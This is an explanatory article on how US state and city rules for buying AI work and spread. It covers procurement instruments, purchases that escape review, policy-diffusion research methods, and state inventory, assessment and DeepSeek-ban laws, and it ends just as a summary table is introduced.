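# How State and City Rules for Buying AI Spread, Converge and Fragment

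## AI procurement rules and who writes them

Public procurement is government buying of goods and services from outside suppliers. An AI procurement rule is any condition, binding or recommended, that a government sets on the artificial intelligence it buys. In the United States, every jurisdiction, meaning a government with its own rule-making power, can write such rules for its own purchases. Jurisdictions include the federal government, states, counties and cities. Some require their agencies to list the AI systems they use. Others require sellers to fill in a questionnaire or sign a statement before they can win a contract, and a few ban particular products by name.

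Purchasing matters because governments buy most of the AI they use. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 statement by Senator Gary Peters that over half of the AI tools in federal agencies came from commercial vendors, and an estimate that the share is higher in states and cities. Five of the seven cities whose staff were interviewed for the paper could not build their own AI. Some agencies do build their own systems. Oregon has run long-term care benefits on its own digital systems since 1995, according to *Outsourced & Automated* (2023), a study of state contracts by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group. But all fifty states also hire private companies to develop and operate AI systems. An agency that buys finished software takes on the seller's choices about training data and what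 the system should predict, and the purchase is often its best chance to question them.

### One purchase, from need to renewal

In 2026 Florida's legislature ordered the state's Department of Children and Families to buy a machine-learning tool that checks decisions on food benefits under the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP). The federal government until recently paid for these benefits in full, but a 2025 federal law requires states that get too many cases wrong to pay a share from October 2027. Florida, with an error rate of 12.97 percent, faced a bill of about $1 billion. The legislature set aside $4 million for the tool and gave the department until September 1, 2026, to buy it. Route Fifty's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) reported that Michigan already had an AI tool that helps staff go through cases line by line.

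The first AI rule can apply when a state defines a need like this one, before it considers any vendor. Florida's legislators defined the need as an error rate low enough to avoid the penalty. They required few safeguards beyond compliance with existing federal and state rules. In an August 3 letter from Rep. Frost's office (2026), seven of the state's members of Congress quoted the budget text and asked what proof of accuracy and protection against bias Florida would require, and how people could appeal. The state may now have less reason to hurry. By September, state economists expected a 2026 error rate high enough to postpone the penalty until October 2029, because the same law gives the worst-performing states more time, according to WLRN's *Increasing SNAP error rates could be good news for Florida (really)* (2026).

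At this first step, the State of California's *Procurement process for GenAI* requires agencies to assess the risk of any generative AI (software that produces text, images or code) before they buy it. Staff fill in the first part of the California Department of Technology's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Risk Assessment* (2025) to find the risk level. If the risk is moderate or high, they complete a second part and must consult the department. The department's shorter form for office software, *GenAI Risk Assessment for General Office Productivity* (2025), excludes automated decision systems and anything that materially affects people's health, safety or welfare, so a benefits tool would need the full form. However, the procedure covers only generative AI, and a tool that predicts which benefit decisions are wrong may contain none.

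The next step is the solicitation, usually a request for proposals, which is a public document in which the agency says what it wants and how it will judge the offers. A government can use it to ask every bidder the same questions about AI. California requires disclosure language in all written solicitations, including those for services unrelated to software, because a consultant may plan to do the work with a chatbot.

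Staff then score the bids. In one city that Johnson and colleagues describe, ten employees could each give every bidder between 1 and 15 points on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications, then met to pick three vendors for live demonstrations. An AI rule affects the scoring only if somebody has made it a criterion or a minimum requirement. Otherwise, a bidder's answers about bias add nothing to the total. Even with a criterion, staff need information to score. *How Cities Use the Power of Public Procurement for Responsible AI* (Polsky and Doty, 2024) describes an agency that could not compare translation tools properly because a vendor called its accuracy figure proprietary.

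Once the agency and the winning bidder have negotiated a contract, the government can enforce what it asked for. According to EPIC, most state AI contracts include at least four documents: the request for proposals, the vendor's bid, the signed offer and acceptance, and any later amendments. A clause often protects only against the harm it names. Michigan's contract for MiDAS, an automated unemployment benefits system, gave the state a right to audit the vendor's data privacy and security program. The system later falsely flagged more than 40,000 residents for fraud, which a privacy audit would not have revealed.

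Rules can require monitoring while a system is in use. California assigns a contract manager to evaluate each generative AI system for as long as the contract runs, and the agency must consult the Department of Technology again if the system's functions change in ways that the first consultation did not cover. Buyers can set new terms at renewal, but that may be years away. *How State Governments Should Purchase AI* (Kim and Kesari, 2026) finds that the state AI contracts in EPIC's collection run for seven years on average, and it recommends that states refuse renewal to any vendor whose system has not passed a test. Amendments can also add new AI services to an old contract, which California treats as a reason for a new risk assessment.

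### Six instruments

AI procurement rules mostly use one or more of six instruments. They differ in who has to do the work and at which step.

| Instrument | Who must act | What the government requires | Usual step |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI inventory | The agency | A list, often public, of the AI or automated decision systems it uses | Use |
| Impact assessment | The agency, often with the vendor's data | A structured review of a system's likely harms and safeguards | Need, scoring or use |
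| Vendor disclosure form | The vendor | Answers about a system's purpose, data, testing and limits | Solicitation |
| Contract clause | Mostly the vendor | An enforceable duty, such as reporting incidents or allowing audits | Contract |
| Vendor certification | The vendor | A signed statement that it has given policies or safeguards | Before the contract |
| Ban on a named product | The agency | A refusal to buy or use that product or its maker's products | Before any solicitation |

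Even an inventory, which seems the least demanding of these requirements, can be hard to compile because governments often do not know what they own. One city employee told Johnson and colleagues that the city had never bought anything related to AI, but coworkers said that it had. California's agencies must record every generative AI purchase in the state's central accounting system. This record comes close to an inventory, but it leaves out anything the state built itself or got for free.

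Impact assessments vary most in their timing. Some cities complete one before choosing a vendor, based on a short statement of purpose. Others need figures on a system's performance, so they must wait until they are considering a particular product. Many of the cities interviewed attached no automatic consequence to the result, while some classified systems as low or high risk and set extra requirements for the high-risk ones, such as written rules for staff and regular monitoring. In California the completed form is confidential, so outsiders may be unable to check the agency's judgment.

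Disclosure forms put the burden of describing an AI system on the seller. The first question on the California Department of General Services' *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Reporting and Factsheet* (2024) is whether the bidder or its subcontractors will use or offer generative AI, and a bidder who answers "no" skips to the signature. The GovAI Coalition, a network of state and local governments that the city of San José launched in 2023, has a fuller form called the AI FactSheet. According to *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), it has 23 open-ended questions, which vendors can answer at whatever length they like. In San José, the privacy office approves low-risk requests at once. For a high-risk system, the office conducts an impact assessment and the vendor must complete a FactSheet, which the city's security and privacy teams then review.

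Contract clauses can make those answers binding. The coalition offers its members a standard addendum, which Polsky and Doty say requires the vendor to keep its FactSheet accurate, explain how the system generates its outputs and show that it manages bias.

Certification is newer in AI procurement. On March 30, 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom gave two state departments 120 days to recommend certifications for AI vendors, which the state may then add to its contracting, according to Ropes & Gray's *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026). Companies would attest to and explain their safeguards against illegal content, biased models and violations of civil rights and free speech, according to the California Governor's Office's *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order* (2026). A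 certification, in which a vendor vouches for its own policies, is quicker to sign than a disclosure form describing a product, but can be harder for a buyer to check.

A ban doesn't require the seller to fill in any forms. The closest federal parallel is the Department of Defense's decision to designate the AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk after it refused to support certain surveillance and weapons uses. Newsom's order lets California's chief information security officer depart from such federal designations, according to Bloomberg Government's *California AI Order's Procurement Play Is a Regulation Shake-up*.

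### Four legal forms

States and cities can establish any of the six instruments through a statute, an executive order, an agency policy or a contract term. That choice determines who may issue the rule, how quickly, and how easily the next officeholder can remove it.

Only a legislature can pass a statute (a city council passes the local equivalent, an ordinance), and repealing it takes another vote, so statutes are durable but usually slow to pass. In *How states are making their own rules for AI*, North Dakota's chief information officer told Axios that the state was at an early stage in AI partly because its legislature meets every other year. Budgets move faster, because a state has to pass one. Florida's legislators wrote their instruction into a spending bill instead of passing a separate AI law, but the conditions apply only to that one-time $4 million.

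Governors and mayors issue executive orders, which bind the agencies under them and can take effect on signature. Pennsylvania still buys AI under an order that Governor Josh Shapiro signed in 2023. But a successor can cancel an order just as quickly, as President Trump did with President Biden's main order on AI on his first day back in office, in January 2025. An order can also do less than its announcement suggests. The law firm Akin Gump notes in *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026) that California Governor Gavin Newsom's order lacks the force of law and does not direct agencies to re-evaluate existing contracts.

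Agency policies are the manuals, forms and procedures that a purchasing or technology department writes for itself or for other agencies. They change often because no one has to vote on them. The 2024 edition of the California Department of Technology's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Risk Assessment* has a revision history that begins in January of that year and lists new questions on staff training and existing policies by June. Another version followed in August 2025. A department head can withdraw such a form as easily as revise it, unless a statute or an order requires the form.

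A contract term has the narrowest reach of the four, since it binds only the agency and the vendor who sign it. But for that one purchase, it may outlast the others, because changing it normally takes the agreement of both sides and the average contract lasts seven years, longer than a governor's four-year term. A new governor who wants stronger safeguards therefore also inherits any weak clauses.

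Governments combine these kinds of rules. In a 2023 order, Newsom told agencies to develop purchasing guidelines. The agencies wrote forms and manuals, and the manuals require particular clauses in contracts. If a later governor cancelled the order, the forms might be dropped too, but contracts already in force would continue unless the state had a right to end them early. Some cities have no formal rule. Staff in one city told Johnson and colleagues that they had deliberately put off a written AI policy until they had heard from residents. In another city, the council had adopted a policy, and an IT director used it to turn down a vendor that would not disclose basic facts about a model's performance.

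### How purchases escape review

Most of these rules apply when an agency publishes a solicitation or negotiates a contract, but agencies acquire much of their AI without doing either. Small purchases are the oldest gap. Cities let employees spend up to a set amount on a purchasing card without competitive bidding, and a procurement director told Johnson and colleagues that the limit is meant to sort purchases by risk, using price as the measure. Price is a poor guide to the risk of AI. A free transcription tool can send residents' information to a company that trains its models on it, and staff in one city had already used such a tool.

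Free trials, donations and research partnerships avoid the procurement process because no money changes hands. The data company Palantir gave New Orleans its predictive policing software as a philanthropic gift. AI also arrives when a vendor adds a feature to software that a government already has under contract. Staff in several cities struggled to switch such features off, and one city stopped paying for the video-call service Zoom because of its AI notetaker. Emergency exemptions and cooperative purchasing, in which one government negotiates a contract that others then join, also remove competition and often the chance to add local terms.

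Central licenses leave a less obvious gap, because an IT department may review a general-purpose assistant once, as an office tool, and leave individual agencies to decide how to use it. Open Contracting Partnership's *The surprising shifts in how the public sector is buying AI*, which draws on conversations with more than fifty practitioners and experts in the United States, Europe and elsewhere, reports that buying is shifting toward central licenses and that AI also arrives through the "side doors" of pilots, grants and built-in features. Johnson and colleagues conclude that most AI tools reach cities without a formal competition. They base this on 19 interviews in seven mostly large cities that they found through contacts, so their evidence is much better for explaining how these routes work than for estimating what share of AI takes each one.

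Some governments have tried to close the gaps. California applies its special contract provisions to moderate- and high-risk generative AI whatever the price or method of purchase. Three of the seven cities set up an AI review that is separate from procurement and can also cover free tools. But such a review usually depends on an employee asking for it, and employees can open a free chatbot in a browser without a purchase order.

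### Three claims about the patchwork

Because so many governments write their own rules, the rules form a patchwork, and people who follow it make three claims about its effects. The first is that the rules raise vendors' safety practices, because firms that depend on public customers would rather meet one demanding standard than sell a different product in every state, as Polsky and Doty argue. The second is that the rules only produce paperwork, which vendors and agencies complete without changing what they do. The third is that state and city rules shape federal and international ones, because higher levels of government adopt what lower levels tried first.

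## How researchers measure whether a rule has spread

The claim that state and city rules shape federal and international ones assumes that one government's rule can cause another's. Researchers call it policy diffusion when one jurisdiction's choice makes another more or less likely to adopt the same policy. Similar rules in two places are not enough to establish diffusion. Suppose two neighboring states start to require vendor disclosure forms in the same year. One state may have copied the other's form, or each may have acted independently after buying similar software and running into similar trouble. Both may also have reacted to a common shock, an outside event that leads many jurisdictions to act at once without copying each other, such as the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Only the copying counts as diffusion. The distinction matters because a mistake in California's form would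 spread to states that copied it, but not to states that were only reacting to ChatGPT.

### Adoption curves

The political scientist Jack Walker began this line of research in 1969. Walker scored the states on how early they had adopted 88 programs, and found that richer states tended to adopt them sooner. Walker also looked for groups of states that adopted programs in a similar order, then checked whether each group lay in one region. Berry and Berry (1990), in *State Lottery Adoptions as Policy Innovations*, pointed out a weakness in this test. If one policy starts in Oregon and another in Vermont, and each spreads to neighboring states, the two orders of adoption will differ, so no regional group will appear even though both policies spread regionally.

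Gray (1973), in *Innovation in the States*, looked instead at timing, plotting the share of states that had each of twelve laws on education, welfare and civil rights, year by year. Such curves are often S-shaped, with a few states adopting early, then many, then a few late. Gray attributed this pattern to contact between officials. In the model, the new adoptions in a year are proportional to A × (L − A), where A is the share of states that already have the law and L is the highest share that will ever adopt it. Adoption is slow at the start, when there are few adopters to copy, fastest when A is half of L, and slow again at the end, when few states are left to persuade.

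Adding contact improved the fit significantly for six of the twelve laws. But the test was weak, because smooth curves are easy to fit. For fair employment laws, a simpler model without contact explained 96.14 percent of the variation, and adding contact raised this to 96.15 percent. Gray also acknowledged that many small, unrelated causes can produce an S-shaped curve even if no state influences another.

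Mothers' aid, one of the twelve laws, shows what a common shock can look like. It paid poor mothers so that they could keep their children at home and out of institutions. Eighteen states adopted it in 1913, only the second year in which any state did, so they had hardly had time to watch each other. Gray found that Progressive Party strength in the previous governor's race averaged 15.2 percent in these states, against 6.5 percent in 28 states that acted later. A White House conference had also promoted home care in 1909. The national movement and the conference reached many states at about the same time, which explains the rush better than copying does.

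Gray also doubted that some states are leaders in general. In only eleven of the 66 possible pairs of laws did the orders in which states adopted the two laws correlate at 0.50 or more, and in sixteen the correlation was negative. New York and California ranked first overall, yet each had not adopted one of the laws. A state's reputation for leading on technology is therefore poor evidence that others follow it on AI purchasing.

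### Four mechanisms and their signs

When one government influences another, researchers want to know why, since a city that copies a rule because it works is better placed than one that copies it because it is fashionable. Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, separated four mechanisms by choosing a sign of each that they could observe in the data. They studied the 675 largest US cities between 1975 and 2000 and three kinds of antismoking law, covering government buildings, restaurants and young people's access to cigarettes.

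| Mechanism | Why a city responds | Observable sign | Change in the odds that a city adopts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | The policy seems to have worked elsewhere | More of the state's people live in cities with the law | Up 49 percent for every ten percentage points |
| Competition | The city fears losing business to its neighbors | Cities within ten miles lack the law and are large relative to the city | Down 33 percent for a one-standard-deviation increase |
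| Imitation | The city wants to resemble a leader | The nearest larger city has the law | About three times as high |
| Coercion | A higher government acts first or forbids local action | The state has its own law, or bans local ones | Down 26 percent with a state law, down 94 percent with a ban |

These estimates come from separate models, one for each mechanism, which also control for traits such as a city's size, income and education. But the measures overlap, because a city can both imitate a larger neighbor's smoking law and learn from it. When Shipan and Volden put all four mechanisms in one model, a larger neighbor's law multiplied the odds of adoption by about 1.6, down from about three. The learning effect fell from 49 to about 38 percent, while the coercion effects hardly changed.

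They also used timing to tell imitation from learning. They reasoned that a city that wants to resemble a leader will copy it quickly or lose interest, whereas evidence that a law works stays useful for years. When they used other cities' laws from two years earlier, the imitation effect fell by nearly half and the learning effect by less than a quarter.

Some of these signs would mislead in a study of AI procurement rules. Shipan and Volden had no direct measure of how well antismoking laws worked in each city, so they measured the opportunity to learn, meaning how many people already lived under the law. This was reasonable because cities rarely repealed antismoking laws and health researchers had shown that they worked. Governments have much less evidence on whether vendor disclosure forms or impact assessments work, so a rise in adoptions could come from imitation as easily as from learning.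 Competition might also have the opposite effect. A restaurant under a smoking ban may lose smokers to the next town, but a vendor that has answered one city's questionnaire can reuse the answers in another, so cities may gain by asking the same questions as their neighbors.

### The yearly chance of adoption

To test for influence, researchers have to account for a government's own reasons to act. Their standard tool is event-history analysis, which Berry and Berry applied to state lotteries in 1990, when political scientists rarely used it. Each observation is one state in one year. A state enters the data when the first state adopts the policy and leaves after adopting it. The states still in the data in a given year are the risk set. New Hampshire, which adopted the first lottery in 1964, contributes a single observation. A state that had no lottery by 1986, when the study ended, contributes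 one for every year. The main model used 857 state-years, and states adopted a lottery in only about 3 percent of them.

The quantity of interest is the probability, p, that a state adopts the policy this year given that it has not done so before. Most later studies model it with a logistic function, which keeps p between 0 and 1:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × own traits + c × peer adoption + year effect

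The left side is the logarithm of the odds of adoption. Own traits might include the state's income or an upcoming election. Peer adoption is the share of the state's peers that already have the policy, and researchers can define peers as neighbors, states of similar wealth or states with the same governing party. The year effect raises or lowers the chance of adoption for every state in that year. Diffusion researchers are mainly interested in c, the coefficient on peer adoption. If c is 0.7, a state whose peers have all adopted the policy has about twice the odds of adopting it as a state whose peers have all not adopted it.

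Berry and Berry used a similar function, called probit, and counted adopting neighbors instead of taking a share. They estimated that in an election year, a state with poor finances and no neighbors with lotteries had a 2.1 percent chance of adopting one. With six neighbors with lotteries, the chance was 30 percent. In the year after an election, in a state with average finances, the same increase in neighbors raised the chance only from 0.1 to 6.5 percent. Neighbors therefore had the most influence where politicians already had a motive to adopt a lottery. The influence also had an obvious cause, since residents could cross the border to buy tickets.

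However, their model had no year effects, and leaving these out can make a peer effect appear where none exists. In an invented case, two of 42 states already require vendor disclosure forms. In year 1, each of the other 40 has a 10 percent chance of adopting the forms, whatever its neighbors do. Then a chatbot scandal makes national news, and in year 2 the chance rises to 50 percent for every remaining state.

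| Invented data | States in the risk set | States that adopt | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, no adopting neighbor | 30 | 3 | 10% |
| Year 1, at least one adopting neighbor | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| Year 2, no adopting neighbor | 12 | 6 | 50% |
| Year 2, at least one adopting neighbor | 24 | 12 | 50% |
| Both years, no adopting neighbor | 42 | 9 | 21% |
| Both years, at least one adopting neighbor | 34 | 13 | 38% |

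Within each year, having an adopting neighbor makes no difference to a state's chance of adopting. But pooling the two years gives an adoption rate of 21 percent for states without an adopting neighbor and 38 percent for states with one. The odds are 9 to 33 and 13 to 21, a ratio of about 2.3, so c is 0.82. The gap appears because most of the states with adopting neighbors are in year 2, when the scandal was pushing every state to act. Adding a year effect accounts for the scandal, and c falls to exactly zero.

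Year effects can also hide real influence. If every state copies California the year after it acts, that year's effect absorbs the whole response, and c is again zero. The method can detect influence only when states in the same year differ in how many of their peers have adopted the rule. Shipan and Volden included year effects and still found evidence for their four mechanisms, partly because the 675 cities they studied have very different neighbors.

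### Party and geography

DellaVigna and Kim (2025), in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, applied a logistic model of this kind to 602 state policies adopted between the 1950s and 2020. They compared several kinds of peers: the one-third of states that were geographically nearest, the one-third most alike in population and economy, the one-third closest in Republican vote share, and the states under the same party control.

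Their measure of peer adoption compares the number of adopters among a state's 15 nearest states with the number expected by chance, so a national wave that reaches all regions alike leaves it near zero. Suppose that 16 of the other 47 mainland states have a policy. If five of them are among the state's 15 nearest, which is about what chance would produce, the measure is 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1. If ten are, it is 0.998.

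In the 1970s, the coefficient for geography was 0.36 and that for vote share was 0.10. By the 2010s, geography was at 0.42, vote share at 0.48, and party control at 0.64 in states where one party held the governorship and both legislative chambers. Geography still mattered, but less than party. Moving from 0 to 1 on the party measure would raise a 5 percent yearly chance of adoption to about 9 percent. The two economists also simulated the spread of a policy introduced in California. With the 1990s coefficients, it spreads through the West and to some similar states elsewhere. With the 2010s coefficients, it spreads mainly to Oregon, Washington and the Northeast, and is less likely to reach Utah and Arizona.

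States with the same party in power may pass similar laws because their voters want the same things. DellaVigna and Kim checked this by controlling for voters' policy views, as measured in surveys, and migration between states. These controls reduced the geography coefficient by nearly half but hardly changed the party-control coefficient. Their strongest evidence of cause and effect is that, since 2000, states that moved from divided to single-party government became more likely to pass laws aligned with that party. They do not treat the peer coefficients as causal, because a common shock that reaches only some states, such as a lobbyist several of them share, would produce the same pattern.

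### Pairs of states and copied text

An event-history model estimates whether peers matter on average, but does not identify which state followed which. To study that, some researchers use a dyadic model, in which each observation is an ordered pair of states in a given year, so fifty states make 2,450 pairs. The outcome is whether the first state moved its policy toward the second's. The explanatory variables describe the pair, such as whether the two states share a border or a governing party, or whether the second is richer.

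Comparing states in pairs produces many observations, but their number can be misleading. If ten states have the same rule and an eleventh adopts it, the data contain ten moves toward another state, although there was only one decision. The eleventh state will appear to follow all ten even if it acted entirely for its own reasons. Careful studies therefore have to include only pairs in which one state had something to copy from the other, and account for the dependence between pairs that share a state.

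Researchers use text-reuse analysis to find direct evidence of copying. A program splits each document into overlapping runs of, say, ten words and counts the runs that two documents share. Unrelated authors rarely write the same ten words in a row, except in legal boilerplate or quotations. A copied passage of 100 words contains 91 such runs, so the count is closer to the number of copied words than to the number of copied passages. Comparing the texts also reveals reinvention, the changes a later adopter makes to a borrowed rule, which a yes-or-no record of adoption leaves out. But two states with identical wording may both have copied a third document, such as a model bill from an advocacy group, without reading each other's rules.

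### Studies of AI policy

Research on state AI policy began by counting bills. Virginia Commonwealth University published an overview of the bills that state legislators introduced between 2019 and 2024. Relatively few became law, and most of those regulated public or private uses of AI, set up commissions or study groups, or updated education and workforce programs.

Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*, a study for the Brookings Institution, compared the number of AI bills in each state with its age structure, income, poverty, governor's party and voting pattern. Their data covered 385 bills, with at least one from every state. They used qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of conditions that go with an outcome instead of estimating a separate effect for each condition. States with many bills had either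 a Democratic-leaning electorate and a younger population, or high income and a Democratic governor. States with few bills had a Republican-leaning electorate, an older and poorer population, or an older population and a Republican governor. Denford and colleagues conclude that a state can lack either the means or the will to act.

This fits the partisan pattern in DellaVigna and Kim's work, but it does not test diffusion. None of the conditions measures what other states had already done, and similar states would act alike even if each decided alone. The outcome is also a weak measure, because introducing a bill is much easier than passing one. According to Brookings' *How different states are approaching AI*, New York had introduced the most AI measures in the 2025 sessions by late June, but Texas, a Republican state, had passed the most. The period is unclear too, because Denford and colleagues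 date their bills to January 2023 through October 2025 in one place and to the 2025 session in another. Brookings' follow-up on enacted laws, *Analyzing the passage of state level AI bills*, had relatively few laws to analyze.

*Regulating AI in State Governments* (2026), in the *International Journal of Public Administration*, does test diffusion. It applies a dyadic model to state legislation on AI security, which covers risks such as data breaches, biased algorithms and deliberate attacks on AI systems. Economic capacity and the professionalism of state institutions explained adoption, but geographic proximity did not. DellaVigna and Kim, by contrast, found that geography still mattered in the 2010s. The results may differ because legislators' staff can find a distant state's AI bill online as easily as a neighboring state's, or because AI legislation is too new for regional patterns to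 have formed.

The most detailed evidence of borrowing comes from state guidance for schools. Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education*, collected 1,539 pages of AI guidance from education departments in 35 states and Puerto Rico. They traced the sources each document cited and separated references to another state from explicit adoptions, in which a state took something specific and acknowledged it. Wisconsin, for example, labels some material as borrowed from Washington.

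They found 61 citations from one state to another, but only eight were explicit adoptions. The other 53 were footnotes, reference lists and suggestions for further reading. Most citations went to a few early publishers, notably Oregon, North Carolina and Washington, whose guidance Memon co-wrote. California published only a month after Oregon, but just four states cite it. States in the same region were no more likely to cite the same sources than states in different regions (p = 0.75). The Democratic share of a state's legislature also did not predict whether its guidance covered topics such as equity of access or deepfakes. This differs from the result of Denford and colleagues, perhaps because an education department can publish non-binding advice without a vote.

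The states' documents had more in common with a nonprofit initiative's guidance than with each other. Twenty-eight of the 36 documents cite TeachAI, which the education nonprofit Code.org helped to launch. Text-reuse analysis found that the documents shared 6,239 ten-word sequences with TeachAI's guidance and had 88 sentences nearly identical to it. Wyoming used TeachAI's template word for word, while West Virginia and Utah adapted it. A researcher who recorded only adoption dates could have mistaken this for states copying each other.

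Even so, a citation is an imperfect sign of influence. Officials can copy without acknowledgment, or cite a document they barely used. Memon and colleagues also analyzed only the latest version of each document. Oregon first issued guidance in August 2023, but they analyzed the June 2026 version, so wording it shares with another state's guidance could have come from either state.

### Few adoptions, nearly all of them recent

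None of these studies isolates AI procurement rules. Memon and colleagues come closest, because 78 percent of the school documents they studied address procurement or implementation, and 83 percent address vendor evaluation. Montana, Michigan and North Carolina give schools scoring guides for judging vendors. But the researchers counted citations and copied phrases across whole documents, so a match may be about student plagiarism rather than questions for vendors.

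Bill counts have a similar problem. University of Florida's *Mapping State AI Regulation 2025* (2026) lists 223 bills on public-sector governance, the largest theme that year, with 30 in New York and 14 in California. That category covers more than purchasing, and it leaves out rules that were never bills, such as California's purchasing forms. Gray's 1973 data also left out anything a state's bureaucracy adopted without a law.

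A better count would still leave few adoptions to analyze. In the invented example above, the data contain 22 adoptions, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the false peer effect runs from about 0.8 to 6.2 times the odds. A researcher with so little data could not tell a sixfold effect from none. Real studies also have few adoptions to work with. By June 27, 2025, according to Brookings, states had passed 22 of that year's 260 AI measures on all subjects. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) counts more than 100 new AI laws in over half the states by July 1, 2026. But pooling laws on deepfakes with purchasing rules assumes that both spread for the same reasons.

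The spread of these rules is also hard to measure because they are so recent. Most appeared after ChatGPT, when public concern and the number of adopting states were rising together, so year effects would absorb much of any real influence between states. Shipan and Volden's test for imitation requires peers that acted at least two years earlier, and few states have had their rules that long. Gray's model requires an estimate of how many states will ever adopt a policy, but the first few years of adoptions give little information about that total. In December 2025, as Denford and colleagues describe, President Trump ordered the attorney general to challenge state AI laws that impede the country's AI leadership and threatened to withhold federal infrastructure funds. If states adopt fewer rules after that, researchers could mistake a response to federal pressure for the natural end of a wave.

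The recency of AI purchasing rules does make it easier to use an older method, asking officials which governments they consulted. Berry and Berry thought this impractical when adoptions are spread over decades, because the officials have often left or no longer remember reliably. Many of the staff who wrote AI purchasing rules are probably still in government, and earlier drafts may still exist. Staff accounts, together with dates and shared wording, can establish that a particular state borrowed a particular clause, but not how often states would have written the same clause on their own.

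## Inventory, assessment and vendor rules adopted by US states since 2018

New York City and Vermont were among the first US governments to legislate on their own use of AI, and both began with a task force. They probably arrived at the idea separately. New York's Local Law 49 took effect in January 2018 and Vermont's Act 137 in May, but Vermont's legislators had introduced their bill in early 2017, some months before the city council had one.

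New York's law was weaker than Council Member James Vacca's original bill, which would have made agencies publish the source code of algorithms they used on residents and let people test those algorithms with their own data. The council settled for a task force that would recommend how to explain and review such systems. In 2019 some task force members complained that the city would not tell them which systems its agencies used. New York did not make agencies report their algorithmic tools every year until Local Law 35 of 2022. Vermont took about as long to require an inventory. Its task force reported in January 2020, and Act 132 of 2022 ordered the state to list all automated decision systems that its agencies developed, used or bought.

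### How inventories spread

Texas passed a similar law, House Bill 2060, in June 2023, and its wording is so close to that of Vermont's act that the two probably share a source. Vermont's act defines an automated decision system as an algorithm that "uses data-based analytics to make or support government decisions, judgments, or conclusions." The Texas definition is nearly identical, except that "government" has become "governmental." Both laws also require agencies to report whether each system "has a known bias, or is untested for bias." But Texas may not have copied Vermont, because a 2019 Washington State bill that never passed had already used almost the same definition. Other states can reuse the text of a failed bill, which a study that counts only enacted laws would miss.

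Connecticut's Public Act 23-16, also enacted in June 2023, went further than Vermont or Texas by tying the inventory to impact assessments. Agencies list each AI system, its vendor and its uses, and record whether it underwent an impact assessment before they used it. From February 2024 the law barred agencies from starting to use a system until they had assessed whether it would cause unlawful discrimination. The act's definition of AI comes almost word for word from the federal defense authorization act of 2018, so another state with the same definition may have taken it from Congress rather than from Connecticut.

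Maryland's Artificial Intelligence Governance Act of May 2024 also requires both inventories and impact assessments for systems that the state considers high-risk. It takes the terms "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI from draft guidance that the White House budget office had written for federal agencies a few months earlier. The Trump administration replaced that guidance in 2025, but the terms remain in Maryland's law.

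Some of the legislators behind these laws also worked together. James Maroney, the Connecticut senator behind the 2023 law, helped organize a working group of state legislators on AI that included Katie Fry Hester, a Democratic senator who backed Maryland's law, and Giovanni Capriglione, the Republican representative who wrote the Texas one. The group formed only after Connecticut and Texas had passed their first laws, so it cannot explain those. It may have influenced later laws, though it focused mostly on rules for private companies.

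New York State's LOADinG Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2024, originally required disclosure, impact assessments and human review. An amendment two months later narrowed it, mainly to a statewide inventory and disclosure of automated hiring tools. In March 2025 Kentucky's Senate Bill 4 created a committee to oversee state agencies' AI and a registry of their generative and high-risk systems. Texas passed another AI law in June 2025, Senate Bill 1964, which added a code of ethics and assessments of the systems that need the closest scrutiny. House Bill 149, from the same session, requires agencies to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system and bans government social scoring.

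Montana's House Bill 178, of May 2025, forbids state and local governments to use AI for certain purposes, such as manipulating people's behavior, and requires a human to review some decisions. It does not require an inventory. New Hampshire passed a similar list of forbidden uses, House Bill 1688, in 2024. Both lists echo phrases that the European Parliament used to explain the prohibitions in the EU's AI Act, such as classifying people by "behaviour, socio-economic status or personal characteristics." These rules affect purchasing only indirectly, since an agency has no reason to buy a system it may not use.

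### Governors' orders after ChatGPT

Governors acted faster than legislatures. At least eleven issued orders on AI in state government between September 2023 and February 2024. Eight were Democrats, including the governors of California, Pennsylvania and New Jersey, and three were Republicans, the governors of Oklahoma, Virginia and Alabama. Oregon's *Executive Order No. 23-26* (Kotek, 2023) is typical of the more cautious orders. In it, Governor Tina Kotek set up an advisory council to recommend an action plan for awareness, education and use of AI in state government.

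A common shock would produce such a burst. ChatGPT had reached every state at once, and by then staff were using it without rules. But President Biden's order on AI came out in October 2023, in the middle of the burst, and governors' offices could read each other's orders online, so copying may also have contributed. Governors have since kept issuing orders at a slower pace. In 2026 Missouri's Republican governor, Mike Kehoe, asked in *Executive Order 26-02* for a strategic framework for AI in state government and a review of the state's business environment for AI. Barrett and Greene's *Increasing Safety in AI Procurement* (2026) treats California's March 2026 order as a change of direction because it starts to push contractors to explain their own AI policies, whereas earlier governors' orders had dealt with the state's use.

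### The DeepSeek bans

Bans on DeepSeek have spread faster than any other AI purchasing rule so far. On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company released a chatbot model that rivaled the leading American ones, and within a week its app was the most downloaded on Apple's US store. Texas Governor Greg Abbott banned it from state devices on January 31, along with several other Chinese apps. New York Governor Kathy Hochul followed on February 10, and Virginia Governor Glenn Youngkin on February 11 with Executive Order 46. South Dakota and Oklahoma banned it in March, and Kansas did so by statute in April.

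States were reacting to the same event, DeepSeek's release, but they also had a common template in their earlier bans on TikTok. More than thirty states banned the Chinese-owned app from government devices in late 2022 and 2023, after South Dakota did so in November 2022. To ban DeepSeek, a governor only had to add a name to a list that the state's technology office already enforced. This helps explain why states took weeks to ban a product but years to adopt inventories, which require agencies to find out what they own. New York and Virginia may therefore have copied their own TikTok bans more than they copied Texas.

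### Who had adopted what

The table lists the main rules in order. The last column names the party that held the governorship and both legislative chambers when the government acted, or reads "divided" where no party held all three.

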